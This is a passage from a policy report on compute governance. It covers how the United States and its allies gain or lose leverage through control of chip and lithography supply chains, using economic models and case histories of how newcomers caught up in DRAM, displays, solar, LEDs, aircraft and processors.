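| Dominant state promises to take only 20 | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A government that expects the largest possible demand does better by giving up the input, even though this destroys 40 of value. In the simplest version of the model, every government does this, trade in the input stops, and the dominant state ends up with no power. One country's exit also makes a shared system less useful to the others, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop".

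Fragmentation is less extreme in the general version of the model. If more use neither improved the home substitute nor changed prices, a government would gain nothing by steering firms towards it, so its best policy would be to do nothing. Chipmaking is far from that case because manufacturers learn by producing in volume.

In the model, the target complies with the threat, so the dominant state never has to stop selling. This fits American pressure on allies better than American chip controls on China, where the refusal to sell is itself the policy. For allies, the model predicts that a Dutch or Japanese government that expects repeated demands from Washington will try to make its firms less dependent on American technology. This would mostly erode American leverage within the coalition, but it would also make the coalition harder to hold together.

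### What the trade data show

To measure power, Clayton and colleagues estimated how much profit firms in each country would lose if the United States or China withheld everything it sells them. They used trade and production data for 2019 and assumed that firms could switch to other existing suppliers.

The United States had the most power over countries close to it, such as Mexico, and China had the most over countries such as Vietnam. Financial services were an important source of American power, whereas almost all of China's power came from goods. The estimates also cover the power of a wider American coalition, which includes all the governments on which compute governance relies. This coalition often supplied more than 80 or 90% of the financial services that a country bought from abroad.

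These estimates do not include a separate figure for chips. They group all goods with non-financial services and assume that buyers can switch between foreign suppliers fairly easily, which is a poor description of lithography machines. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that broad categories can hide narrow ones, such as rare earths, in which one country dominates. The estimates measure losses over the medium term, when firms can find other existing suppliers but cannot build a new industry. They therefore show how much a threat would hurt, but not how long a target would take to escape it.

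### Why a small rival removes so much leverage

The estimates use a standard formula, which also shows why near-total control of an input is worth much more than a large share of it. The formula includes the elasticity of substitution, e, which measures how readily buyers switch suppliers. If e is 3, a supplier that raises its price by 1% relative to the others sells about 3% less relative to them.

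Suppose a buyer spends a share s of its budget for some input on suppliers that the dominant state controls. If it loses them, the cost of getting the same benefit from the remaining suppliers multiplies by

(1 − s)^(−1/(e − 1))

The term 1 − s is the share of spending that already goes to suppliers outside the dominant state's control. The smaller it is, the more the buyer has to expand its purchases from those suppliers, and a low elasticity makes that more expensive. The table shows the result for three elasticities. Clayton and colleagues used 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else, and 3 is an illustrative value in between.

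| Share the dominant state controls | e = 1.78 | e = 3 | e = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 11 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

Most of the damage to the dominant state's leverage comes from a rival's first few points of market share. With an elasticity of substitution of 3, losing access raises costs to 4.5 times their old level when the dominant state has 95% of the market, 2.6 times when a rival has cut its share to 85%, and 2 times when its share is 75%.

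*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), an article by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, applies this to American officials who take comfort in China's small share of world finance. They argue that a Chinese alternative with 10% of the market would be enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of the pressure. They think the same reasoning helps explain why the 2022 financial sanctions on Russia had a somewhat muted effect. Russia had developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it seized Crimea in 2014.

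A country can therefore gain a lot of security by diversifying in a few sectors. Suppose the American coalition supplies 90% of a country's imported financial services and 50% of its other imports. With the elasticities above, and assuming for simplicity that spending on home and foreign suppliers stays in fixed proportions, moving a dollar away from the coalition's financial services reduces the coalition's power about 32 times as much as moving a dollar away from its goods.

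The formula uses the share of spending on one type of input, so an input can be a tiny part of the buyer's total costs and still be dangerous to lose. Akimitsu similarly argues that in AI supply chains, a higher price for an upstream input barely changes the cost of the final product, so the real threat is losing the input altogether.

The formula fits lithography only loosely. For EUV machines the share is 100%, so the formula gives an infinite cost. That is too high, because chipmakers can do some of the same work with immersion DUV. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve the buyer without raising their prices. That may be reasonable for a small country that turns to a rival with 10% of the world market, but not for a buyer as large as China, which would need far more machines than such a rival could make.

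The effect on compute governance depends on the scheme. If factories outside the coalition made a tenth of the world's AI chips, a chip registry could still record the other nine tenths. But threatening to withhold chips would no longer do much to make a medium-sized buyer accept on-chip monitoring.

A new supplier inside the coalition would not reduce the coalition's share as long as the supplier's government cooperated. But a member whose firms supplied a tenth of some input could remove most of the others' leverage by leaving, so even a fairly small member would have a strong bargaining position.

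### Why restraint can preserve power

The last row of the first table shows how a dominant state can gain by limiting how much it takes. If it promises to take only 20, the target keeps 80, more than the 60 it would earn alone. The target therefore keeps using the input, and the dominant state collects 20 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result for their basic model. If the dominant state promises to take a small enough fraction of what firms earn, both it and the foreign countries are better off than under full fragmentation.

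The promise has to be credible, because the dominant state would gain by breaking it once other countries depend on the input. Clayton and colleagues suggest that institutions such as the World Trade Organization help make such promises credible. In their account, the United States accepted rules that limited its own behaviour partly because the rules kept other countries inside a system that it dominated.

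In the model, restraint means demanding a smaller payment. Chip policy has no exact equivalent, but Washington could commit to using its control over chips only for a narrow purpose, such as refusing very large orders from buyers who will not register them. Other governments would then have less reason to pay for alternatives than if they expected Washington to use that control in trade disputes.

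The Cold War offers some support. Western governments coordinated their controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), the control regime grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection. This is evidence that overuse strains a coalition, but it is weaker evidence about substitutes, since the same study finds that CoCom failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and a country that can get a technology has less need to build its own version.

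### Selling an input to a rival power

The coercion model has only one dominant state. *The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds a second, and its leading example is the sale of American chips to China.

In the model, two powers each make an upstream good, such as chips, and a downstream good, such as AI services. Each power's downstream industry uses upstream goods from both powers and becomes more efficient as it grows. Some countries can buy AI services from only one power, while "boundary" countries can buy from both. Each power first decides how heavily to tax or subsidise its chip sales to the other power. It then threatens to withhold its AI services from the countries that buy them unless they meet its demands.

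Chip sales to China are profitable for the United States, but they also improve the Chinese AI that a boundary country would fall back on if it refused an American demand. Whether the profit outweighs this drawback depends mainly on whether American and Chinese AI can substitute for each other. The table gives invented figures for one boundary country.

| | Earnings with both powers' AI | Earnings with Chinese AI alone | Most Washington can demand |
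|---|---|---|---|
| Close substitutes, US sells chips to China | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Close substitutes, US withholds chips | 95 | 50 | 45 |
| Separate uses, US sells chips to China | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Separate uses, US withholds chips | 80 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose chip sales earn a profit of 10. If the two countries' AI services are close substitutes, Washington gains 15 in leverage and loses 10 in profit by withholding chips, so it withholds them. Clayton and colleagues call this containment. If the services have separate uses, Washington gains no leverage by withholding chips, so it keeps selling, which they call accommodation.

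In the full model, the choice between accommodation and containment is a matter of degree. An accommodating power still taxes its chip exports to earn more from them, and it may press boundary countries to buy more of the rival's AI, because that sells more chips. A containing power taxes chip exports more heavily and presses boundary countries to avoid the rival's AI. Containment is also more likely when boundary countries find the power's own AI more profitable to use. Boundary countries can do quite well under containment, because the two powers' demands partly cancel out and each power provides an alternative to the other.

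The interests of a government and its chipmaker can diverge here. In the close-substitutes case, Washington gains 5 overall but the chipmaker loses its profit of 10, so the company would oppose the policy even if everyone agreed on the facts.

The model leaves out the main drawback of containment, which is that it can encourage the rival to develop substitutes. It assumes that Chinese AI firms need American and Chinese chips in fixed proportions, so they cannot replace American chips with domestic ones however expensive the American ones become. Clayton and colleagues sketch, but do not solve, an extension in which each power can invest in its own version of the other's input. They give China's advanced chip industry as a case where high American export barriers could prompt such investment. If they did, some of the leverage gained by withholding chips would be temporary.

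Accommodation would not remove China's reason to invest either. In another extension, the two powers threaten each other and then settle, much as the United States has used chips and China has used rare earths. Neither carries out its threat, but a home substitute still improves the terms a country can get. Clayton and colleagues also conjecture that a rising rival weakens the dominant state's reason for restraint. If the rival will erode its advantage anyway, the dominant state has less future power to protect and may demand more now, even from its allies.

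### How well the models fit the chip industry

The coercion model and the two-power model both treat each industry as many small, identical firms that take prices as given. But at the chip industry's chokepoints, ASML and TSMC each dominate a step in the supply chain and have interests of their own.

This first affects whether threats are believable. In the coercion model, the dominant state can punish one small firm without harming itself. But if Washington stopped TSMC from using American technology, Nvidia would lose its main manufacturer, so TSMC has reason to doubt that Washington would do it.

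It also changes whom Washington should threaten. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the example of lithography machines, whose sale to China the United States could try to stop by pressing either ASML or the Dutch government. Small firms are easier to coerce because each ignores how its own compliance weakens the others' alternatives. A government takes this into account, but threatening it lets the dominant state use its power over one industry to get a concession in another.

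ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, so Washington can't play it off against rivals and loses much of the advantage of pressing firms directly. But Washington has direct leverage over ASML through Cymer, its light-source business in California. It can also combine threats. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026) shows that a state gains power by linking many relationships, such as access to chips and access to the dollar. Even if the United States lost one chokepoint, it would have others.

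Clayton and colleagues assume that a government can direct its own firms as it likes, which they describe as a simplification, particularly for Western democracies. In practice, a firm that would lose a large market can lobby, go to court or design a product that barely meets the rules. These responses affect how tight the controls are, and so how much room a foreign substitute has to grow.

A monopolist can also defend its position in ways that a small price-taking firm cannot. Like the supplier in Katz's model, ASML could cut its price to keep a Chinese chipmaker from switching to a domestic machine, but only if it were allowed to sell in China. An export ban takes away the monopolist's best means of discouraging new competitors. The models leave out this effect, so they understate how likely substitution is.

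### If the target would build substitutes anyway

This may matter little for China if its government has already decided to become self-sufficient. The United States would then gain nothing by holding back, so it might as well use its chokepoints while it has them.

The coercion model is consistent with this reply. Targets act on what they expect before any threat is made, and *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) argues that this anticipation uses up the threat's power in advance. Holding back today therefore helps only if it changes their expectations. A single year of generous licensing would probably not shift Beijing's, because a later administration could easily reverse it.

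American economists mostly expect the controls to encourage Chinese production. The Clark Center's *Chip War* reports a poll in which 63% of respondents, weighted by confidence, agreed that US controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over ten years, and 4% disagreed. David Autor of MIT thought China's own restrictions on Nvidia chips showed it had firmly decided to end its dependence. The coercion model predicts such restrictions, because a government that fears coercion discourages its firms from using the foreign input even when they can buy it.

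But a government's decision does not determine how fast the substitute improves. While foreign chips and machines are available, private firms will tend to prefer them, so Beijing has to pay or compel its firms to use worse domestic ones. A foreign embargo removes that need by giving domestic suppliers customers who cannot buy elsewhere. Clayton and colleagues found from company earnings calls and analysts' reports that Chinese firms raised their research spending after the US chip controls.

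An embargo can also slow the development of a substitute by withholding what a country needs to build it. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said in a Clark Center poll that her research had changed her mind, and that past export controls and limits on Chinese investment had slowed China. In the same poll, 57% of respondents were uncertain whether the controls would do much to maintain American dominance over ten years.

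These two effects suggest treating chips and chipmaking equipment differently. In the coercion model, the dominant state gains by selling its input cheaply, which keeps foreign alternatives small, and by discouraging investment in those alternatives. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, Pottinger (2023) discusses a similar way to discourage investment, a "jet-engine strategy" that would prolong China's reliance on imports by restricting tools and subsystems rather than finished chips. He warns that it could be costly.

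Selling finished chips freely would reduce demand for Chinese ones, but it would also give Chinese developers the computing power that the controls are meant to deny them. A government that mainly wants to keep its leverage for later has a reason to sell chips and withhold chipmaking machines, while one that wants to limit Chinese AI now has to withhold both, even though this creates a market for Chinese chipmakers.

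## Case histories: equipment makers that sold to their customers' rivals

Proposals to restrict chipmaking machines are based on the assumption that a country with the machines will learn to make its own chips. Some evidence on this comes from industries in which companies that supplied machines or key parts to the leaders also sold them to newcomers. This has happened repeatedly since the 1980s, and several of the newcomers overtook the leaders. The best-known cases are memory chips, flat panels, solar cells and LEDs. Newcomers have progressed much more slowly in airliners.

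### Memory chips

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the main working memory of computers and the kind of chip used in HBM. American firms led the business in the 1970s, Japanese firms took over in the early 1980s, and South Korean firms overtook them in the 1990s. *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity* (Shin, 2015) traces both changes.

Japanese chipmakers imported 70 to 80% of their equipment in 1976 but only about half by 1980, because Japan already had an engineering industry that could build such tools. South Korea had no comparable industry. It made its first commercial DRAM in 1984. In 1989, when it was already a major producer, it still imported 97% of its equipment and 90% of its raw materials. Samsung became the world's largest DRAM maker in 1992.

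Part of Samsung's advantage came from the terms toolmakers offered. A larger silicon wafer holds more chips, but it needs new machines that may not work well at first. Samsung moved from 6-inch to 8-inch wafers before its Japanese competitors did. At normal prices, the 8-inch equipment cost 1.4 times as much per wafer as the 6-inch equipment and produced 1.8 times as much, which would have cut the equipment cost per unit of output by 22%. But the chip industry was in a recession, and toolmakers gave heavy discounts to a customer willing to try their new machines. Samsung paid 1.2 times as much, so its equipment cost per unit fell by 33%.

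The same kind of discount later protected Samsung's lead. Samsung was the first to order 12-inch equipment in volume, and paid 1.3 times the price of 8-inch equipment instead of 1.7 times, for 2.3 times the output. Toolmakers favoured whoever would place the first big order for a new machine, which was a challenger in the 1980s and the market leader by 2000. Shin found that no new country or company had taken the lead in memory in the two decades after Samsung did.

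The South Korean state did little to start the country's semiconductor industry. A public research institute argued in a confidential report that only a country with more than 100 million people, income above $10,000 per person and domestic demand for more than half of its chips could support one. In East Asia, only Japan qualified. Samsung went ahead anyway, and the country's large family-owned business groups paid for the factories out of their other businesses. During the 1980s, they invested more than half of their chip sales revenue.

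Samsung got more valuable help by accident from a trade dispute. In 1986, after American complaints about cheap Japanese chips, the United States and Japan signed an agreement to protect American chipmakers that in effect set a minimum price for DRAM. Chuma and Hashimoto (2008), in *Moore's Law, Increasing Complexity, and the Limits of Organization*, cite an estimate that a 4-megabit chip cost about four dollars to make around 1992 and sold for about twelve. The agreement also financed Samsung, whose chip sales grew by about 40% a year between 1986 and 1995.

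Japan's share of the DRAM market fell from more than 70% around 1990 to about 10% by 2008. Fujitsu, Toshiba and Mitsubishi Electric left the business between 1998 and 2002, and Hitachi and NEC moved theirs into a joint company. The foreign toolmakers did much better. For example, the Korean newspaper ETNews reported that the American firm Lam Research had decided to move a research centre to South Korea to be near Samsung and SK Hynix.

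The Chinese company CXMT is now attempting the same rise. It was founded in 2016, according to China Daily's *China greenlights IPO registration of major memory chipmaker CXMT* (2026), and made its first mainstream DRAM chip in 2019, according to Liao's *CXMT IPO*. Industry sources quoted in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026) estimate that its share of the world market rose from 4% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% in the first quarter of 2026. It gained partly because the established makers were switching their factories to server memory. Unlike Samsung in the 1980s, CXMT cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines. Morningstar's investment researchers expect its share to reach 10% in 2026, but they don't expect it to take a material share of AI memory, largely because of its restricted access to equipment.

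### Flat panels

The liquid-crystal display (LCD) industry, which makes the flat screens in laptops and televisions, moved between countries twice. When high-volume production of large panels began in 1990, Japan had at least 95% of the market, according to Asakawa's *Metanational Learning in TFT-LCD Industry* (2007). By 2004 Taiwan had 38%, South Korea 36%, Japan 22% and China none. By 2024 China had 72%. The 2004 and 2024 figures come from *How Innovative Is China in the Display Industry?* (2024), a study by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank.

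In compute governance terms, the first move shifted market share within the coalition, and the second shifted it to countries outside. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan together still held 96% of the market in 2004, but only about 30% in 2024.

Japanese machine makers played a large part in the first move. When Japan's panel makers cut back their investment during the 1990s, their machine and materials suppliers were eager to sell elsewhere. The machine makers wanted more orders, and do not seem to have been trying to strengthen their bargaining position against their old customers, as a supplier does in the Shapley example. The old customers did not object much, and were pleased that more buyers would share the cost of developing each new set of tools.

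Much of the critical knowledge was built into these machines. Robots did most of the handling in a panel factory, so once the first company or two had got a generation of equipment working, a new production line was "essentially turnkey", or close to ready to run on delivery. The first companies had a much harder job. Often nobody had fully assembled and tested their larger machines before, and the toolmakers' engineers and the factory's own had to work together to get the line running.

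South Korean and Taiwanese firms avoided that difficulty by starting with older generations of equipment, which engineers already understood and had documented. American firms preferred to jump to the newest technology, which Asakawa considers one reason why no appreciable production emerged in the United States.

Newcomers also got know-how directly from Japanese panel makers. Samsung and LG hired Japanese engineers who had lost their jobs in the downturn of 1993–94, and then invested heavily in 1995–96. In 1999 a Mitsubishi affiliate that lacked the money to build its next factory in Japan helped the Taiwanese firm Chunghwa Picture Tubes build one instead. It also trained many Taiwanese operators and engineers at its Japanese plant. Other Japanese companies quickly made similar arrangements with Taiwanese partners. The effect of the machines is therefore hard to separate from that of the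 licences and the people who came with them.

Asakawa thinks that government money was a minor factor in South Korea and Taiwan, although other researchers disagree. In China it was clearly a major one. ITIF estimates that BOE, a leading Chinese panel maker, received $3.9 billion in subsidies between 2010 and 2021. A new panel factory can cost $7 billion and take three or four years to build. Subsidised factories drove prices down until foreign companies could no longer justify building more. ITIF also blames extensive theft of foreign technology.

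Japan's display-equipment makers kept their position longer than its panel makers did, because they exported their products or invested abroad instead of licensing their technology. Japan still had 66% of the display-equipment market in 2006, according to the trade publication The Elec. South Korean toolmakers have since taken the lead in several types of machine, often ones developed jointly with local panel makers, though Japanese firms still lead in the most expensive equipment.

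RIETI's *Knowledge, Heavy Manufacturing and Competitiveness* summarizes research on the industry that suggests why those customers mattered. In the 1990s the US government offered money to American panel makers and their suppliers if they worked together. None of the companies that accepted and worked only with one another succeeded. The American suppliers that succeeded went to Japan and worked with the leading panel makers there.

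### Solar cells

Solar cells are simpler to make than memory chips or display panels, and equipment makers sold complete factories for them, known as turnkey lines. Suppliers included Centrotherm and Roth & Rau in Germany and GT Solar and Spire in the United States. PV Tech's *Oerlikon Solar tops VLSI Research list of solar turnkey line suppliers* cites a market-research firm's view that these lines were particularly attractive to companies with little or no experience in the industry.

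Suntech, the most famous Chinese solar company of the period, instead started with largely second-hand equipment, according to *Revisiting the history books*. Its first line opened in 2002 and could make 10 megawatts of cells a year. Suntech's founder had trained in Australia, and an engineer from the University of New South Wales's solar laboratories found the machines and got them working. A week after Suntech's line opened, the German company SolarWorld opened a 30-megawatt turnkey line that had cost €40 million. People who already knew the process could evidently get by with cheaper machines.

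*Innovation and international technology transfer* (de la Tour, Glachant and Ménière, 2010) reports that by 2008 China made more than a third of the world's solar cells, more than any other country. Suntech had opened its first line six years earlier. For most of that time the demand came from Europe, especially Germany, where the government subsidised solar power. Foreign investors provided much of the money for equipment. Beijing's largest loans to the industry came after 2009, when Chinese firms were already the leading producers, so the state did more to keep the industry growing than to start it.

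Some of the equipment makers then lost their Chinese customers. GT Advanced Technologies, formerly GT Solar, once supplied many Chinese plants with reactors for making polysilicon, the purified silicon used in solar cells. Bernreuter Research's *Chinese equipment makers capture domestic polysilicon market* describes how Chinese firms won the contracts for a later wave of plants. The Chinese toolmaker Shenzhen S.C New Energy now sells turnkey cell factories abroad, according to TaiyangNews' *Shenzhen S.C Expands Overseas Turnkey Strategy With Localized Service Model*.

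### LED tools

A light-emitting diode (LED) starts as very thin crystal layers that a machine grows on a wafer from hot gases, a process called metal-organic chemical vapour deposition (MOCVD). Around 2011 the German company Aixtron had 54% of the market for these machines and the American company Veeco had 44%, according to Compound Semiconductor's *China LED Production Ready for Lift-Off*.

China began to subsidise its LED industry in 2009, paying a large part of the cost of each machine. It had 13% of the world's capacity to make LED wafers in the third quarter of 2010, and forecasters expected its share to reach 32% by early 2012. LEDinside's *China's Turbid MOCVD Market Still Lacks International Trust* complained that most of the subsidy money ended up with the two foreign toolmakers, which held more than 90% of the Chinese market for the machines. At its peak, Veeco made more than half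 of its sales in China.

In 2011 the government also started supporting Chinese toolmakers. Four of them, including AMEC, were preparing for production by 2013, according to LEDinside's *MOCVD System Shipments to fall 46% in 2013*. By then local governments had stopped subsidising purchases of machines, and LED makers had 20 to 30% more capacity than they needed, so they could bargain hard. AMEC and another Chinese firm, Topesch, had 11% of the market in 2016, according to LEDinside's *Veeco's Patent Infringement Case against SGL to Impact Chinese MOCVD Manufactures*.

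AMEC came to dominate the market for LED machines. *The transformation of Veeco*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, attributes this to subsidies, low research costs and a willingness to sell tools at cost. It adds that patent problems made it hard for AMEC to sell the machines outside China. Aixtron had already lost much of the LED business to Veeco and had turned to machines for lasers and power electronics.

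The first round of subsidies probably helped cause the second. Aixtron and Veeco gained a large market in a few years, but the buyers were dozens of new factories close to Chinese toolmakers, under a government that disliked paying foreigners for the machines. If Aixtron and Veeco had refused to sell, Chinese toolmakers would have had fewer experienced customers to learn from, but also less competition.

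### Aircraft engines

General Electric supplied the engines for Airbus's first airliner, the A300, which entered service in 1974. Boeing was then the dominant aircraft maker and an important engine customer. Airbus grew with money from European governments, and in 2003 it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. The engine makers benefited from Airbus's growth. CFM International, a joint venture between General Electric and Safran of France, now sells engines for both companies' narrow-body jets. *China Eastern Picks CFM LEAP-1A Engines for 101 A320neo Family Jets* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that China Eastern Airlines chose CFM engines for 101 Airbus jets in November 2026, along with spare engines and long-term services.

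CFM also supplies COMAC, the Chinese state-owned company that makes the C919, a competitor to those Airbus jets. *Made in China 2025* (Blaugher, Gordon and Dagher-Margosian, 2025), a staff review for a US congressional commission, reports that the C919 is behind its original plans. COMAC unveiled the aircraft in 2015 and promised the first delivery for 2019, but it arrived in December 2022. In 2024 COMAC delivered 13, which met 7% of Chinese demand for airliners, against a target of 10%. European regulators do not expect to certify the C919 before 2028, and at the time of the review only Chinese-owned airlines had confirmed orders.

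COMAC set up several joint ventures with foreign aviation companies to get access to their technology, but a few established firms kept the most valuable know-how to themselves. Buyers also learn much less from an engine than from a solar production line. An engine helps their aircraft fly well, but they don't learn from it how to design a wing, run an assembly line or get a safety certificate.

The C919's Chinese replacement engine, the CJ-1000A, was still in trials in 2025 after a decade of work, and COMAC had yet to test it on the aircraft, so the company remains exposed to US export controls. The US Department of Commerce has begun to limit the number of parts it licenses for export to COMAC (ch-aviation, *US caps aircraft parts exports to COMAC*). COMAC had delivered a total of 43 C919s by the end of September 2026 (Global Times, *C919's average daily flights per aircraft approaching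 Airbus A320's level*, 2026). In December 2026, CAPA reported that COMAC's deliveries had fallen 35% that year and attributed the fall to tighter access to Western engines and electronics (*What's behind COMAC's slowing pace of deliveries in 2026?*).

### How long it took

The table lists these cases along with two in which newcomers did worse: American panel makers and Chinese makers of high-end machine tools, the computer-controlled machines that cut precise metal parts. Times run from the start of the newcomer's serious production unless the table gives another starting point.

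| Newcomer | Start | Position reached | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwanese panel makers | 1999 | 38% of world market, 2004 | 5 |
| Chinese LED toolmakers | 2011 (state support) | 11% of market, 2016 | 5 |
| Chinese solar-cell makers | 2002 | Over a third of world output, 2008 | 6 |
| Samsung in DRAM | 1984 | Largest producer, 1992 | 8 |
| South Korean panel makers | 1995 | 36% of world market, 2004 | 9 |
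| CXMT in DRAM | 2016 (founding) | 8% of world market, early 2026 | 10 |
| Chinese panel makers | 2004 | 72% of world market, 2024 | 20 |
| Airbus | 1974 | More deliveries than Boeing, 2003 | 29 |
| COMAC | 2015 (C919 unveiled) | 7% of Chinese demand, 2024 | Unfinished |
| Chinese high-end machine tools | 2015 (state plan) | 16% of Chinese market, 2022 | Unfinished |
| American panel makers | 1990s | No appreciable production | Failed |

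The times are only roughly comparable. Reaching an 8% share is much easier than leading the world market, and some newcomers had a substantial share well before the date in the table. Chinese panel makers, for example, must have been important competitors long before they had 72% of the market.

The choice of cases matters more than these differences. The five quickest cases in the table, the ones people usually cite, average 6.6 years. If the three unfinished or failed cases would each take more than ten years, the median for the whole table is ten. Even that median makes newcomers look more successful than they are, because people remember the large failures, and most companies that bought good machines and went bankrupt a few years later were never written up as case studies.

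Shin builds on the work of Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian who explained how Germany and Russia industrialised after Britain, but acknowledges that Gerschenkron's framework cannot explain failures because he derived it from successful latecomers. Shin also points out that the lead changed hands in only one of the chip industry's three main segments, memory. By 2015 Intel had led in microprocessors for more than four decades, and American companies still led in the design of specialised chips.

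A government plan offers a fairer sample because planners choose the industries before anyone knows how they will turn out. In 2015 China set targets for ten sectors, and Blaugher and colleagues judge that it broadly met them in half. It did best in sectors such as electric vehicles, ships and electrical equipment, where it had long-term state support, supply chains controlled by its own firms or large economies of scale. It missed its targets where a few incumbents dominated and newcomers faced large upfront costs and closely guarded technology, as in aviation and integrated circuits. Lithography and leading-edge chipmaking fit that description very well.

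Many of the targets were extremely ambitious, however, so missing them is not the same as failing. Chinese firms' share of their home market for high-end machine tools rose from 8% to 16% between 2018 and 2022. But those firms still depend heavily on components, control systems and software from Fanuc of Japan and Siemens of Germany, which also sell to the same factories. Fanuc, Siemens and Mitsubishi together hold 69% of the Chinese market. So far, Fanuc and Siemens have equipped their own competitors without losing the market to them.

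### Whether chipmaking follows the same pattern

In all the fast cases, newcomers could buy the machines they needed, whereas China has never been able to buy EUV machines. COMAC's recent trouble shows how a supplier's government can hold back a newcomer that still depends on foreign parts, although the C919 was already years late before parts supply became a serious problem.

The fast cases also involved machines that had much of the manufacturing process built in. This was most true of solar cells, and also of panels once the first factories of each generation were running. Leading-edge chipmaking is more like running one of those first factories. A company that adopts the newest machines has to work out how to use them together over hundreds of steps and find the causes of faulty chips, and it learns most of this from its own production.

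Memory chips provide the best evidence that this knowledge stays with the factory. In the 1990s the leading memory makers could all buy machines on the open market, but their results differed widely. Chuma and Hashimoto compare successive versions of each firm's 16-megabit chip. By 1996 NEC had shrunk its chip to 71% of its 1991 size, while Micron's was 28% of that 1991 size, so Micron could fit about two and a half times as many chips on the same area of silicon. Samsung cut the time it took to make a 64-megabit chip from 90 days in early 1996 to a little over 30 in late 1998, when Japanese firms still needed 60 days or more.

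Japanese chipmakers were ahead of Samsung in research but slower to reach mass production. They presented far more papers than Samsung at the main technical conferences until the mid-1990s, and Toshiba had a sample of a 16-megabit chip in 1989, slightly before Samsung. But Samsung was the first to mass-produce 16-megabit chips, in 1991. Shin attributes this partly to Samsung having its design and production engineers work together at the same site from the start.

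Engineers who change employers can take factory experience with them. In 2001 a senior Samsung engineer left for Hynix, now SK Hynix, and introduced Samsung's production methods there, which Shin considers crucial to the company's recovery. The Japanese engineers who went to work for Korean panel makers had a similar effect. Export controls on machines don't prevent this, and hiring one experienced engineer costs a factory far less than buying a lithography machine. But one engineer knows only part of the process, and leading-edge production now involves many more steps than memory production did in 2001.

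Within the coalition, Samsung and Intel can buy the same EUV machines as TSMC but have not caught up with it. Samsung, for example, has struggled with its yields. This suggests that a chipmaker needs more than a machine maker willing to sell to everyone to match TSMC.

China's chip industry shows a similar pattern. Its firms' share of the world's capacity to make older logic chips, of the 28-nanometre class and above, rose from 19% in 2015 to 33% in 2023, much of it using imported machines. But in 2020, two years before the United States imposed broad export controls, China made only 16.6% of the chips it used, though it had hoped to make half. Blaugher and colleagues attribute this shortfall partly to newcomers' difficulty in matching the leaders' pace of innovation, and think the controls probably caused further delay.

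ITIF estimates that nearly 70% of the steps in making displays and semiconductors are similar, and expects Chinese panel makers' skills to spill over into chips. The most advanced panel factories are already comparable to 7-to-10-nanometre chip factories in cost and complexity. But a new leading-edge chip factory can cost more than $30 billion, over four times as much as a large panel factory.

The solar and LED cases also suggest that a toolmaker that sells machines to a newcomer can eventually lose its own market, because the new factories give local toolmakers nearby customers to develop machines with. A ban on sales also brings local toolmakers customers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that Chinese makers of chip equipment still lag in most types of tool but have gained ground in several, and expects export controls to help them further. But under a ban, local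 toolmakers can't buy foreign machines to take apart and try to match, as their predecessors in solar and LEDs could.

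## Case histories: second sources in chips and the ASML monopoly

Samsung and the Asian panel makers rose partly because equipment makers wanted another customer. Customers can also want another supplier, as IBM did for the processor in its first personal computer, and that demand helped turn AMD into Intel's main rival. Three decades later, Intel, TSMC and Samsung depended on very few makers of lithography machines, but they chose to strengthen the leading one.

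### IBM's second source

When IBM created its personal computer in 1981, it wanted Intel's processors, but only if a second company could make them too. AMD was a natural choice because it already had a licence to Intel's patents, and between 1971 and 1981 it had been the second source for 12 chips and the original source for none.

Intel and AMD signed a ten-year agreement in February 1982. According to AMD's 1994 *Form 10-Q*, Intel got a second source for its processors, and AMD got products without spending time reverse-engineering them. In this kind of arrangement, the original maker can supply a tape from which the second source makes its masks, the templates for printing a chip. Each company earned points for the products it contributed and could exchange them for the other's new designs, according to Electronic Design's *A Conversation With Judge J. Barton Phelps*.

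AMD gained the right to make the 286, the next important PC processor. But Intel refused to share its successor, the 386, which it introduced in 1985, arguing that AMD had not earned it. Tech Monitor reported Intel's complaint that AMD had contributed only a hard-disk controller to the processor family, and that the controller was late and partly based on an Intel chip. Intel allowed only IBM to make the 386, for part of IBM's own needs, according to Intel's account in Vice's *The subtext of the trademark battle over Intel's numbers*.

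AMD took the dispute to arbitration in 1987. The arbitrator ruled in 1990 that the agreement did not entitle AMD to the 386 design, but in 1992 he awarded AMD rights to the chip as a remedy for Intel's conduct. Slater, who covered the ruling at the time, thought it was much better for Intel than many had expected. California's Supreme Court upheld the award in 1994.

Intel's refusal fits Farrell and Gallini's theory that a monopolist invites competition to reassure customers who have not yet committed. By 1985 computer makers had built their products around Intel's processors, so Intel had much less need to reassure them. The theory may not fully explain the refusal, since the arbitrator partly agreed with Intel about AMD's contributions. IBM had less reason to object to the refusal because it could make some 386s itself.

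AMD began selling its own 386 in 1991, more than five years after Intel. Its first processor that could beat Intel's best was the Athlon, released in 1999, 17 years after the agreement. AMD then accused Intel of paying computer makers to shut it out, much as the incumbent does in Rasmusen's model of exclusive contracts. Under the settlement terms that AMD published, Intel must not offer discounts to customers in return for excluding AMD or delaying their purchases from it.

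Intel and AMD are both American, so this erosion happened inside the coalition. AMD also had advantages that a new lithography firm would lack. Intel gave it working designs, and it could make the chips with equipment anyone could buy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and a newcomer would have to work out for itself how to assemble them.

### How ASML passed Nikon and Canon

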